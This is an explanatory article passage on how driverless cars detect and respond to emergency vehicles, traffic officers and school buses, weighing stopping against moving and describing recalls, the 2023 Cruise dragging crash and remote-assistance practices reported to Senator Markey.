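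The cause is flare, in which light from the emergency lamps spreads across the image and changes where the vehicle looks bright or dark. These areas change with every flash, so the detector's confidence rises and falls from frame to frame, depending on the flash pattern. The effect appeared mainly in the dark.

This matters less for most robotaxis than the drop from 0.98 to 0.03 suggests. Both figures come from a single pair of images, and SSD is a general-purpose detector, not Tesla's driving software. A robotaxi with lidar would still detect the fire engine as a large solid object. Good tracking software also keeps track of an object for a while after a camera stops detecting it. But lidar can't detect the colour of a lamp, and it is worse than a camera at distinguishing a fire engine from a delivery truck. If flare overwhelms the cameras at night, the car may avoid hitting the engine but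 still fail to recognise that it is at a fire. People working next to the lights could also be harder to identify.

In 2023, San Francisco crews got stopped driverless cars moving by switching off their own emergency lights. The cars had probably detected the lights and stayed stopped because of them.

Combining sound and vision makes both more reliable. If the microphones place a siren at 170 degrees and the rear camera shows flashing red lights at 172, the two almost certainly come from the same vehicle. A siren with no matching lights could be round a corner, behind a bus or on somebody's radio. This comparison only works if all the sensors share one coordinate system, so Seegert's team calibrated their microphones against the lidar.

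### Predicting its path and making room

Once the car has identified an emergency vehicle responding to a call, its prediction software should treat moves that would be very unlikely for a taxi as much more likely, such as driving in the oncoming lane, running a red light or going the wrong way down a one-way street.

The software should also take into account where the emergency vehicle needs to go next. When Engine 12 was stuck behind the rubbish truck on 17th Street in 2022, it needed the gap beside the truck. Software that simply extended the engine's current motion would have predicted that it would stay where it was.

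The planner then has to choose among three manoeuvres:

- **Pull over.** This suits a car in moving traffic with a siren behind it and space at the kerb.
- **Hold.** A car approaching a junction that an ambulance is about to cross should stop short of it.
- **Clear the lane.** A car already standing in the emergency vehicle's way has to move, perhaps by driving forward to the next wide spot or backing up.

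Clearing the lane is the hardest task for the software, because it has to find a space that the emergency vehicle won't need and reach it without hitting anyone. The right choice can also change within seconds, for example when a car has correctly stopped at a junction and a fire engine then starts to turn into its street and needs its lane.

The duties can also conflict. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off while the bus's red lights were still flashing. In that account, the report mentions features Waymo built in to avoid impeding priority vehicles.

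### Cones, hoses, tape and smoke

When crews reach a fire, they usually switch off their sirens, and a driverless car loses many of the cues it had while they were on their way. The car then has to stay out of the scene rather than make room for passing emergency vehicles, and good siren detection helps very little with that.

The main difficulty is that the software has to recognise a closed road from the way objects are arranged. A row of cones set diagonally across a lane means that the lane is closed, but a stack of the same cones on the back of a truck doesn't. Similarly, a fire hose is a barrier when it lies across the road but not when it is on the engine. Every crew also arranges things a little differently, using whatever they have to hand. On Clay Street in March 2023, the crew used caution tape and boards.

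Some of these things are also hard for sensors to detect. Caution tape is about 7.5 centimetres wide. If a lidar's beams are 0.1 degrees apart vertically, they are nearly 9 centimetres apart at 50 metres, so the tape could fall between them. At 16 metres, the stopping distance from 25 miles an hour in the earlier example, the gap is under 3 centimetres and two or three beams should hit the tape. A city robotaxi with such a lidar could detect the tape in time if its software did not filter out a few faint returns as noise. At 65 miles an hour, the same assumptions give a stopping distance of about 85 metres, where the beams are 15 centimetres apart and could miss the tape.

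Driving software may ignore a fire hose because the hose lies almost flat and the software has to disregard many small bumps to keep the vehicle moving. Smoke scatters laser light, so the software can misclassify a harmless cloud as a wall. Smoke can also hide a firefighter from the cameras. Flares are small points of light on the ground, which are hard to distinguish from reflections on a wet night.

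The car's map can make matters worse by showing a closed street as open because it was open that morning. Software that relies too heavily on the map will treat scattered cones as clutter in a usable lane, but if it relies on the map too little, the car will obstruct the road by stopping for every cone that has fallen off a truck.

Roadworks use many of the same markers as emergency scenes, and Waymo has had trouble with those too. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed by Waymo in June, its cars could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. The filing gives two possible causes: failing to recognise the construction zone, and "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". Better detection would solve only the first. In the second, the planner may have had all the information it needed but ranked the closed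 area as the lesser danger. The same could happen at a fire if a car swerved into a coned-off lane to avoid a fast vehicle behind it.

### Reading a traffic officer

When someone is directing traffic, the software has to find that person, interpret the gesture, work out which driver it is meant for and judge whether the person has any authority to give it.

Gesture recognition usually starts with a simplified skeleton. The software estimates where the shoulders, elbows and wrists are in each frame, then follows them through a second or two of video. Movement matters because a raised hand may mean "stop" or be the start of a wave. If a camera spreads a 60-degree view over 1,920 pixels, a hand 10 centimetres wide covers about six pixels at 30 metres. That is enough to follow the arm but hardly enough to tell a flat palm from a pointing finger. Heavy gloves, a rain cape or darkness make gestures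 harder to recognise, although an illuminated baton helps.

An officer in the middle of a junction often gives two signals at once, holding one line of cars with the left hand and beckoning another with the right. A driverless car has to estimate which way the officer is facing and which lane each arm refers to. Human drivers work this out partly through eye contact. An officer cannot make eye contact with an empty car, and may not know whether it has detected the signal until it moves.

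A vehicle also has to judge whether the person directing it has the authority to do so. Uniforms, reflective vests and a nearby patrol car are all evidence, but construction workers wear reflective vests too, and a plain-clothes detective may not wear one. Hogan, who covered the November recall for the motoring site InsideEVs, asked what a robotaxi should do if someone who isn't a police officer waves it through a red light. A sensible rule would require much stronger evidence before obeying a signal to go than a signal to stop, because stopping for a stranger usually causes a delay of only a few seconds, while driving through a red light on a stranger's word could kill someone.

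Even that rule would let anyone hold up a robotaxi by standing in front of it with a raised hand. Worse, a stuck car may keep blocking an ambulance while an officer tries to wave it out of the way, because the software requires more proof of authority than it can get.

Hogan raised another awkward case, in which police divert traffic onto a road where the robotaxi isn't allowed to drive, such as a freeway. The car then can't obey the officer without breaking its operating limits. Waymo made this more likely in November when it withdrew its cars from freeways.

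### Remembering an order: the November recall

An order to stop lasts until the officer releases the driver. Human drivers take this for granted, so if a bus blocks their view of the officer, they wait for it to pass and look again.

Waymo's cars did not always obey officers directing traffic. On 19 November 2026, the company filed a recall over intersections with manual traffic control. The recall followed a collision in which one of its cars had followed an officer's directions but the officer was then "temporarily obstructed", according to *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal. According to NHTSA's notice, as relayed by *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026) from the Chinese news service Jiemian (界面新闻), a car that had stopped in response to an officer's hand signals might not remain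 stationary. It could then enter the intersection without permission, raising the risk of a crash.

So the cars could read the gesture, at least well enough to stop, and the failure came afterwards. One plausible explanation is that the software deleted the order to stop along with its record of the officer. Driving software keeps a record of each person and deletes it if the person stays out of view for long enough. If the order was stored only in that record, the car would then have treated the junction as an ordinary one, perhaps with a green light. Other faults could cause the same behaviour, such as misreading a gesture when the officer reappeared.

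A better design would store the order separately and distinguish an officer who has left from one the car can't see. The car's lidar measures the position and size of the bus, so the software can calculate which part of the junction the bus hides. The order still applies if the officer was last standing in that part, but if the spot is in plain view and empty, the officer has probably walked away.

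A short gap in a car's view of an officer should make no difference, because the officer's order probably still stands. If officers hold traffic for 30 seconds on average and each hold is equally likely to end at any moment, the chance that an order still stands after *t* seconds out of view is e^(−*t*/30). That chance is about 90 per cent after three seconds, 37 per cent after 30 seconds and 2 per cent after two minutes. A car that drove off after 30 seconds would be taking a large risk to save a little time.

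A driverless car can't treat an officer's order to stop as permanent, because officers sometimes leave without releasing the traffic they stopped, for instance when the traffic lights come back on. A car that kept waiting for the officer's signal would block the lane until somebody intervened. It needs other evidence that the hold is over, such as the cars next to it moving off or the patrol car leaving. If there is none, it should ask for human help.

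The recall covered 4,488 vehicles with Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems that were running software older than a 17 September release, according to 界面新闻. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report that put the number at 3,871. The higher figure is almost certainly right, because it comes from NHTSA's notice and Rivers gives it too. The lower one probably came from the June recall, which covered about that many vehicles.

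Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November, Claims Journal reported, almost two weeks before it filed the recall. The public learned of the defect only after Waymo had dealt with it. Waymo finished the update 50 days after the September release, so if that release contained the fix, as the cut-off date suggests, some cars kept driving among traffic officers without it for up to seven weeks. A company may have good reasons to introduce new driving software gradually, since a bad update could affect thousands of cars at once.

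It is harder to establish whether the fix works. Waymo said that no collisions or injuries had been reported in the closed-lane incidents behind a second recall filed the same day, but this did not cover the manual-control recall, which followed a collision. NHTSA is investigating whether an earlier Waymo update failed to stop its cars from passing school buses. An update that handles a passing bus may also fail in a case its engineers did not test, such as two officers taking turns at the same junction.

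### The highway patrol's traffic break

That same month, a Waymo on a California freeway tried to pass a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic in a manoeuvre called a traffic break, or rolling roadblock. One or more patrol cars join the freeway, switch on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. This opens a long gap in the traffic ahead, in which crews can clear debris or deal with a crash. Officers also use it to slow drivers before they reach an accident round a blind bend.

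According to Rivers, the Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder to overtake before police blocked it. California's freeway ban followed soon after, mainly because driverless vehicles had repeatedly entered construction zones.

The patrol car's movement was the order, and no officer made a hand signal, so even perfect gesture recognition would not have helped. Rivers places the incident a day after three Waymos had driven into a construction zone, so it probably happened around 10 November. The hand-signal update had reached the whole fleet by then, which is consistent with gesture recognition not being the problem.

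Driving software could go wrong in a traffic break. The police car ahead moves slowly from side to side, and each time it crosses to the left, space opens on the right. A planner that rewards progress will tend to use that space. The usual rule for a police car stopped at the roadside, which is to move over and pass with care, is also wrong here, because the police car is moving and the officer wants everyone to stay behind it.

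Hogan recalled being confused by his first traffic break but staying behind the patrol car anyway, because an officer swerving across the road with lights on probably did not want to be passed. He did not need to know what the manoeuvre was called or why the police were doing it. He also thought that this Waymo was unlikely to have hit anything, given how good the cars are at avoiding collisions, but that may be too generous. A traffic break lets people work on a road they believe to be empty, and a car at 65 miles an hour needs about 85 metres to stop, even with hard braking. Someone picking up a ladder from the middle lane will probably not be watching for a car.

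Waymo could add a rule that its cars must never overtake a moving police vehicle that has its emergency lights on and is weaving across lanes. A car that followed this rule unnecessarily would lose only a minute or two. Hogan expects the company to work through situations like this one at a time, recall by recall, much as people learn from experience. Robotaxis have an advantage over people because one car's mistake can lead to a correction for every car in the fleet. But the first car to encounter a new situation still does so on a public road, and police can improvise new ways of directing traffic faster than a company can write rules to handle them.

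## When stopping is the wrong response

A robotaxi will usually stop and request help when it can't tell whether an officer has cleared it to go or whether a row of cones closes its lane. Stopping is right most of the time, but it also led to many of the blockages in the San Francisco fire department's reports. Waymo and Cruise both built software to move cars out of the way, but each company's software sometimes moved cars that should have stayed still.

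### The case for stopping

The damage in a crash depends largely on the vehicle's kinetic energy, which rises with the square of its speed. A car at 25 miles an hour has 25 times the energy it has at 5, and a stationary car has none, so it can't run over a paramedic kneeling in the road.

Stopping also gives a human assistant time to look at the scene. If the car was wrong to stop, the assistant can correct the mistake a minute later, but nobody can undo a collision with a pedestrian. Software that can't make sense of a scene may well be wrong about which path through it is safe, which makes its estimate of the danger of moving very unreliable.

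Crews can plan around a car that stays where it is, as Truck 5's crew did on Post Street in July 2023. Their work would have been much riskier if the Cruise car had kept changing position while they carried ladders past it.

Stopping has some crash risk. Cruise recalled software in 2024 because its cars could brake unexpectedly, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* lists the danger that a driver following closely will hit the car from behind. This is a fairly weak objection to stopping, because the danger comes mostly from the sudden braking and falls once the car is standing still with its hazard lights on.

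Stopping can move the risk from the car to people who are waiting for help. If a robotaxi stops and blocks a fire truck, its passenger and nearby pedestrians are safe, but someone waiting for a ladder at a top-floor window is in more danger. The car's sensors can't detect that person, and the delay won't appear in the company's crash statistics. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that a minimal risk condition, despite its name, doesn't guarantee the lowest overall risk.

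The time gained by stopping is also useful only if someone can act on what they see. In April 2023, a Waymo worker understood what Truck 11's officer wanted, but the car still did not move.

### The freezing robot

Robotics researchers knew about this kind of paralysis long before robotaxis carried passengers. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) examines mobile robots moving through crowds of people whose paths are uncertain. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the robot's planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot freezes in place or makes pointless manoeuvres to avoid collisions.

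One cause is that uncertainty about where people will be grows with time. If the software knows nothing about a person's direction, someone walking at 1.4 metres a second could be anywhere within 4.2 metres of their present position after three seconds. Those positions form a circle 8.4 metres across, wider than two ordinary traffic lanes. A cautious planner that has to avoid the whole circle can't get past even one person. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) calls this an "uncertainty explosion".

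Trautman and Krause found that freezing had little to do with the quality of individual predictions or the uncertainty in them, so better prediction alone is unlikely to cure it. Suppose a robot 60 centimetres wide meets a row of people walking towards it with half-metre gaps between them. Even if it knows exactly where each person is heading, none of the gaps is wide enough. In practice, two of them would shift a little and let it through. A planner that assumes people's paths are fixed doesn't account for this, so the robot stays where it is.

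The remedy is to predict the robot's movement and everyone else's together, so that the planner accounts for how people will respond to the robot. In experiments reported in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, a planner of this kind did about as well as people steering the robot remotely, in crowds of nearly one person per square metre. A planner that did not model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A simpler planner, of a type common in museum guide robots, failed above 0.55 people per square metre. Trautman, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that these two comparison planners capture the main features of nearly every existing method.

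So a planner that ignores cooperation can be less safe as well as slower, which counts against the idea that overcautious software at least avoids harm. But the result applies only partly to emergency scenes, because people in a crowd can step aside, while a patient on the ground or a firefighter holding a charged hose can't. The crew on Hayes Street in January 2023, for example, didn't move aside for the Cruise car. A car also does far more damage than a small robot if it wrongly predicts that someone will make way.

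A driving system that expects people to cooperate would have to recognise who can't. At an emergency scene, the most useful cooperation comes from someone who is actively making room, such as an officer who holds back traffic and waves the car out.

### When moving is worth the risk

Even a planner that finds a way out has to decide whether to take it. A rough rule is to compare the expected cost of moving with the expected cost of staying. The car should move if

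*p* × *C* < *q* × *t* × *L*

where *p* is the chance that moving causes a crash, *C* is the cost of that crash, *q* is the chance that a responder needs the lane, *t* is the number of minutes the car would otherwise block it, and *L* is the cost of each minute's delay. *C* and *L* need the same unit, which could be dollars or some measure of injury.

The numbers in this table are invented, and serve only to show how the rule works.

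| Invented example | Empty street | Active scene |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that moving causes a crash (*p*) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Cost of a crash (*C*) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Chance that a responder needs the lane (*q*) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 |
| Minutes the car blocks the lane (*t*) | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of each minute's delay (*L*) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected cost of moving (*p* × *C*) | 100 | 1,000 |
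| Expected cost of staying (*q* × *t* × *L*) | 1 | 5,000 |

The car should wait on the empty street, where the expected harm from moving is a hundred times that from staying. Moving is ten times as dangerous at the active scene as on the empty street, but the car should still move there because somebody probably needs the lane.

The rule also gives a break-even time, *p* × *C* / (*q* × *L*). This is 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours, on the invented empty street and two minutes at the active scene. At the active scene, the car should stay put if a remote assistant can reliably clear the lane in one minute, but try to move if help takes ten. Whether stopping is a safe default therefore depends partly on how quickly a distant human can take over.

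The answer depends heavily on *p*, the chance of a crash, which is the number the car is least able to estimate. If *p* were really 1 in 100 at the active scene, the expected harm from moving would be 10,000, twice that of staying. A confused car could easily misjudge *p* by a factor of ten. This uncertainty is probably the best argument for stopping, and it applies even when responders badly need the lane.

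A car that edges forward may also get stuck again, taking the risk without freeing the lane. Multiplying the right-hand side by the chance that the move succeeds accounts for this. At the hypothetical active scene, waiting would be the better choice if that chance were below one in five. The harm from a minute's delay also varies widely in real emergencies, from enormous for a patient in cardiac arrest to almost none for one with a sprained ankle.

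An operating company has an incentive to underestimate *L*. If its car hits someone, the company faces lawsuits and may lose its permits, so it has to take *C* seriously. But patients bear most of *L*, and it is usually hard to prove that a particular delay harmed them. A company that considered only its own costs would set *L* close to zero, and its cars would then almost never move.

Regulators could make the same mistake if they judged automated driving systems only by collisions, because a car that stopped in front of a fire engine would then score well. Morrison, in *National AV Safety Forum*, said that NHTSA is working towards minimum competence standards for these systems, and asked which aspect of performance to measure.

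The rule also helps explain why some cars in San Francisco seemed to stay stopped near flashing emergency lights. The lights raise *p*, because people may be working in the road, but they also raise *q*, often by much more, because someone may need the lane. Software that responds only to the rise in *p* will keep the car stopped where a stopped car does the most harm.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

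Waymo's cars had features meant to keep them from impeding priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses, and these features let the cars allow for the second effect. According to the recall that Waymo filed with NHTSA in December 2025, the features had worked alongside the rest of the software without causing this problem.

The problem began with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September. It changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car that was correctly yielding to a stopped school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. It then drove on to clear the way while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

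In terms of the break-even rule, the software had greatly overestimated *q*. The bus driver needed everyone to stay still while children crossed, and the bus did not need the lane. The software had to tell whether another vehicle needed the car to move or to wait, and it sometimes got this wrong. A robotaxi near a fire faces the same problem, because one fire engine may be trying to get past while another has parked across the road to keep traffic out.

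The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus and then passed it. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. On 30 October, the company decided to send out a fix without waiting for its next regular release. The fix reached cars in stages from 5 November, and the last car was updated on 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case.

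Waymo decided on 2 December to recall 3,067 driving systems and filed the recall eight days later. The company knew of 12 traffic citations related to the behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions.

After the fix, the car no longer gives moving out of another vehicle's way priority over staying stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. Taken literally, this applies even if the vehicle behind is an ambulance. Staying stopped is surely right while children are in the road, but a human driver would pull forward as soon as the last child had reached the pavement, perhaps before the bus driver had folded in the arm.

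Federal regulators at NHTSA had already opened an investigation in October 2025, after a Waymo drove around a stopped bus in Atlanta. The car went past the bus's crossing arm, close to students who were getting off, and then past the stop arm on the other side. The agency thought earlier cases were likely because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

Waymo said its update made the cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But Austin's school district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after the company had reported making the changes. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, a 24 November email from NHTSA to Waymo, Topka (2025) cited 19 incidents in the city and asked whether Waymo would stop driving there at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district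 had requested.

Education Week (2026) reported that the district had documented 23 incidents by 23 January 2026, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents, opened its own inquiry. The pace seems to have slowed since the autumn, with four more cases in two months, though schools were closed for part of that time.

Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, according to Education Week. If any of them happened before the August release, the fault described in the recall can't have caused it. There may have been more than one cause of Waymo's cars passing school buses, and correcting that fault would not have fixed the others.

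On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether a recall had solved the problem. The agency will also look for the causes of the later incidents, most of which came after Waymo had finished the recall update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

Waymo's fix may have lowered the rate of school bus incidents even though most of those NHTSA counted came after it. The defective release was on the road for about two months, while NHTSA's first investigation stayed open for nearly a year after the fix, so even a much lower rate could have produced more incidents. The agency also kept the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March. That is encouraging,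 but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires somebody to record the car and pursue the case. Still, a complete fix should have left very few incidents, so Waymo probably corrected a real fault without solving the whole problem.

### The Cruise car that pulled over

Cruise had designed its cars to move out of traffic after many kinds of collision. On the night of 2 October 2023, one of them did this while a pedestrian was underneath it.

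Cruise (2024) published an investigation it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with an engineering analysis by the consultancy Exponent. A human driver in a Nissan hit a woman crossing Fifth Street at Market Street in San Francisco, and the impact threw her into the path of the Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 miles an hour, ran over her, and stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting her.

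At that point, the car was in the safest state available to it. It stayed there for about a twentieth of a second, then drove forward another 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles an hour, dragging her along the road.

Exponent traced the movement to a mistaken classification. The software located collisions using what it had been tracking just before impact. The pedestrian was lying so close to the front of the car that its lidar could detect only a raised leg, bent towards the adjacent lane, so the software classified the collision as a side impact. A frontal collision with a person would have triggered an emergency stop, but for a side impact the software selected a milder response, moving to the outermost lane and stopping there.

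The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software did not classify the position as a suitable place to stop. Two errors together sent the car forward. It stopped again only because one wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a fault in the vehicle. Otherwise, Koopman notes, it might have dragged her as far as 100 feet.

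Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without finding out what had happened. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which covered 950 driving systems, said that updated software would have kept the car stationary in the same situation.

In the recall, the company estimated that its collision software could cause another crash with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At two million miles a week, Waymo's pace in October 2025, a fleet with the same fault would have such a crash every 5 to 50 weeks.

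Quinn Emanuel's clients were Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and the firm's commissioned report contains nothing about General Motors' internal discussions, as the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) observed. The public copy of Exponent's analysis has many redactions. Koopman advises readers to assume that both documents present Cruise as favorably as possible. But the facts about the second movement are probably reliable, because they embarrass Cruise and the recall supports them.

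Koopman also suggests that Cruise's engineers may have designed the cars to get out of the way quickly because the company had faced heavy criticism for cars that stopped and blocked streets. He offers no direct evidence for this. If he is right, these complaints helped to cause another kind of harm, and nobody in the argument seems to have noticed that San Francisco's campaign against blocked streets carried this risk.

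He recommends that a car wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision, even under public pressure to clear the road. A very short wait might have been enough here. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, while it was still moving, and one of them had seen the pedestrian thrown onto its bonnet. With the invented figures for the active scene, the loss from a ten-second wait is only about 83, against 1,000 for moving. Rescuers arrived about eight minutes after the crash and asked the remote staff to keep the car exactly where it was.

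### Alternatives to a fixed default

The simplest improvement is to stop somewhere other than the lane. According to Exponent's analysis, Cruise's cars already varied their response with the severity of the fault. With a moderate fault, the car would pull over. With a worse one, it would slow down gradually and stop clear of places such as junctions. It would stop in its lane only if it had lost its main driving system completely.

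This scheme ranked the car's options by how well it could still drive. A robotaxi at a fire usually has working hardware, so it also needs to choose a stopping place that leaves room for the crew. The kerb may be a poor choice if there is a hydrant next to it or a ladder truck has to park there. The October crash happened while a car was pulling over to the side of the road. Koopman would require a car to know the position of every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone underneath it, before it moves.

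A company can also set different defaults for different scenes. After any contact with a person, the car should stay still until a human has looked. If a siren is behind it and the road ahead is clear, it should keep going until it can pull over. If it meets hoses or tape, it should stop well short and, if the road behind is clear, back away. Each rule depends on the car recognising the scene correctly. Cruise's software already chose its response according to the type of collision, and the car dragged the pedestrian because the software got the type wrong.

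Software that isn't confident which scene it is in should therefore risk the mistake that would be easier to correct. That is usually an unnecessary stop rather than an unnecessary movement, but a stop becomes harder to correct with every minute an ambulance waits. A sensible default might be for the car to stop and call for help at once, then attempt a slow, short move if nobody has answered by the break-even time. It should never attempt this move after a collision, because even at walking pace a car can badly injure someone trapped under it.

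The most promising approach is to avoid getting stuck. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for robots in crowds that predicts where pedestrians will walk and marks out the area where the robot might freeze or get in people's way. The robot then changes speed and direction early enough to stay out of that area. In difficult tests, the method cut freezing by more than 80 per cent compared with earlier methods. The tests were in simulation and indoors with real robots, so they are weak evidence of how well the idea would work for cars.

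A robotaxi could apply the same principle by keeping an escape path as it drives. It would leave enough space to steer around the vehicle in front, and record the last driveway or wide spot it had passed. Before entering a narrow street, it would check that it could get out. If the Cruise car on 17th Street in April 2022 had been programmed not to stop where a fire engine couldn't get past, it could have waited a few car lengths back, before the rubbish truck, leaving Engine 12 room to pass.

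An escape path lets the car make its decision while the street is still calm and *p* is low. On ordinary days, though, a car that hangs back from narrow gaps and leaves long spaces in queues will irritate the drivers behind it, some of whom will fill the space. Planning an escape path also can't help a car that is already boxed in by traffic when an ambulance turns into the street. Somebody still has to look at the scene and work out which way the car can go.

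## What remote assistants can and cannot do

A remote assistant, who may be thousands of miles away, is usually the first person to look at the scene around a stuck robotaxi. Assistants normally answer a car's request within seconds. On the evening of 20 December 2025, after a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, Waymo's cars sent far more requests than usual and assistants answered late. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.

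Six weeks later, Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work. Their replies, which begin with a letter from the driverless-truck company Aurora (2026), leave out a good deal. Markey's office used them to write *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), which it describes as the first detailed examination of the job.

### From the car's request to its next move

The driving software requests remote assistance when it can't decide what to do, for example at an unusual road closure. Waymo's cars sometimes also send a request as an extra check when the software could proceed confidently without help. Waymo's system then matches the request with an available assistant certified for that type of question. Some questions are simple, such as whether the cabin is clean, while others require the assistant to suggest a path round an obstacle.

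The assistant then looks at the car's sensor data. At Zoox, staff can see and hear the car's surroundings and see the software's next planned move. Motional's cars send a proposed plan with the request, and the assistant can approve it or suggest another, such as two lane changes in a row to get past a blocked pick-up area.

The software checks the assistant's answer against its own sensors before acting on it, and may delay or reject it. Waymo's reply to Markey describes a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make space and the assistant suggested merging again. Waymo says assistants answer requests in "a matter of seconds" on average, and that its cars resolve the vast majority of them before anyone replies.

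Remote assistance works only if the car's software detects that something is wrong. Waymo's assistants don't watch the cars for signs of trouble, and Tesla's can't connect to a car unless the company's system assigns it to them. The two Cruise cars that dragged a trolley wire up Clay Street in 2023 had apparently not detected it, so nothing would have prompted a request for help. In a case like that, someone at the scene has to call the company.

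The software is also limited in its ability to check an assistant's answer. All seven companies assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But the National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from an assistant, Markey's office reported. A car can reject a path that would take it into a cyclist because its sensors detect the cyclist. It is much less able to reject an assistant's wrong answer to a question that its own software could not answer confidently.

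### Remote driving

Of the seven companies, only Tesla told Markey that its staff may drive a car remotely, which it described as a last resort. Staff can take over only when the car is moving at 2 miles an hour or less, and the software then limits them to 10 miles an hour. They can also move a car a short distance forwards or backwards. Tesla says it allows this so that it can promptly move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or its own field staff.

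Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but that some American and Chinese competitors do. It does have a similar tool for cars that have stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained assistant can prompt the car to move forward at 2 miles an hour, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. By February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training.

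The main objection to remote driving is delay, because video takes time to reach the remote driver and the command takes time to travel back. If each leg takes 150 milliseconds, a car travels 3.4 metres at 25 miles an hour before even an instant response could reach it, 1.3 metres at 10 miles an hour, and about 27 centimetres at 2 miles an hour. A second of reaction time adds 4.5 metres at 10 miles an hour, which is far too much near a paramedic kneeling in the road, but only 90 centimetres at 2 miles an hour.

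A stuck car often needs to move only a short distance to let a fire engine past. Even at 2 miles an hour, it would cover 10 metres in about 11 seconds. Waymo's refusal to let its staff drive is therefore hard to justify by signal delay alone, at least for a stationary car on a city street with a good connection. A company might still reasonably worry that the cameras would miss someone close to the wheels, or that a hacker could take over the controls. But a patient may be waiting while the assistant keeps suggesting paths that the software won't take.

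### Staffing, licences and network delay

Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty and 3,000 cars as of 17 February 2026, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 cars for each assistant. None of the other six replies gives a headcount.

The number of cars per assistant may have risen since. Herger put the fleet at about 4,000 to 4,500 in October. If Waymo still had 70 assistants on duty then, each would have covered 57 to 64 cars. Waymo says staffing doesn't need to grow as fast as mileage, because its cars send fewer requests per mile as the software improves. But they may send more in new cities. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) described cars that kept running into situations they had no script for.

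Every company refused to tell Markey how often its cars get human help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret, but its other numbers give a rough upper limit. If each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 assistants working nonstop can give 1.4 million answers a week. Waymo's cars were driving more than four million miles a week, so they could have received at most about one answer every three miles. If the assistants were busy a quarter of the time, the rate would be one every 11 miles.

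Motional said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote sessions in 2022 and about 6 per cent now. The drop shows that the cars got better at passing obstacles relative to everything else they need help with, but it does not show whether they need help less often overall.

The replies and follow-up messages from the companies give the following picture. Delays are one-way, in milliseconds (ms).

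| Company | Can remote staff drive the vehicle? | Where staff work | Network delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not given |
| May Mobility | No | Michigan | 100 to 140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | No | Nevada | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | No | United States | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Yes, as a last resort, up to 10 mph | Texas and California | Not given |
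| Waymo | No, apart from the 2 mph tool | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | No | United States | 333 ms at worst |

Waymo was the only company with assistants overseas. Those in the Philippines need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one, and Waymo trains them in local road rules. Assistants at the other companies hold US licences, except for a few at Motional who can't get one because of a physical disability. Markey considers the overseas staff a danger, partly because the delay is longer and partly because road rules differ between countries.

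Markey's point about delay seems weak. The extra 100 milliseconds makes little difference when a car is standing still and has already waited several seconds for a person to read its request. The report cites research by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make driving dangerous, but that research is about remote driving. The report acknowledges that no study or federal standard has set a limit on delay for remote assistance. The licence question deserves more attention, because the assistant in the school-bus case gave a wrong answer. Markey's office asked whether that assistant had a US licence and whether the video was out of date, but had no evidence on either.

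The time an assistant needs to understand the scene probably matters much more than network delay. Someone who has just checked the inside of a car in Phoenix may have to use several camera views to work out why a street in San Francisco is full of hoses and who is in charge there. None of the seven companies told Markey how long this takes. Waymo's average of "a matter of seconds" includes the simplest questions, so it is a poor guide to how long an assistant needs at a fire scene.

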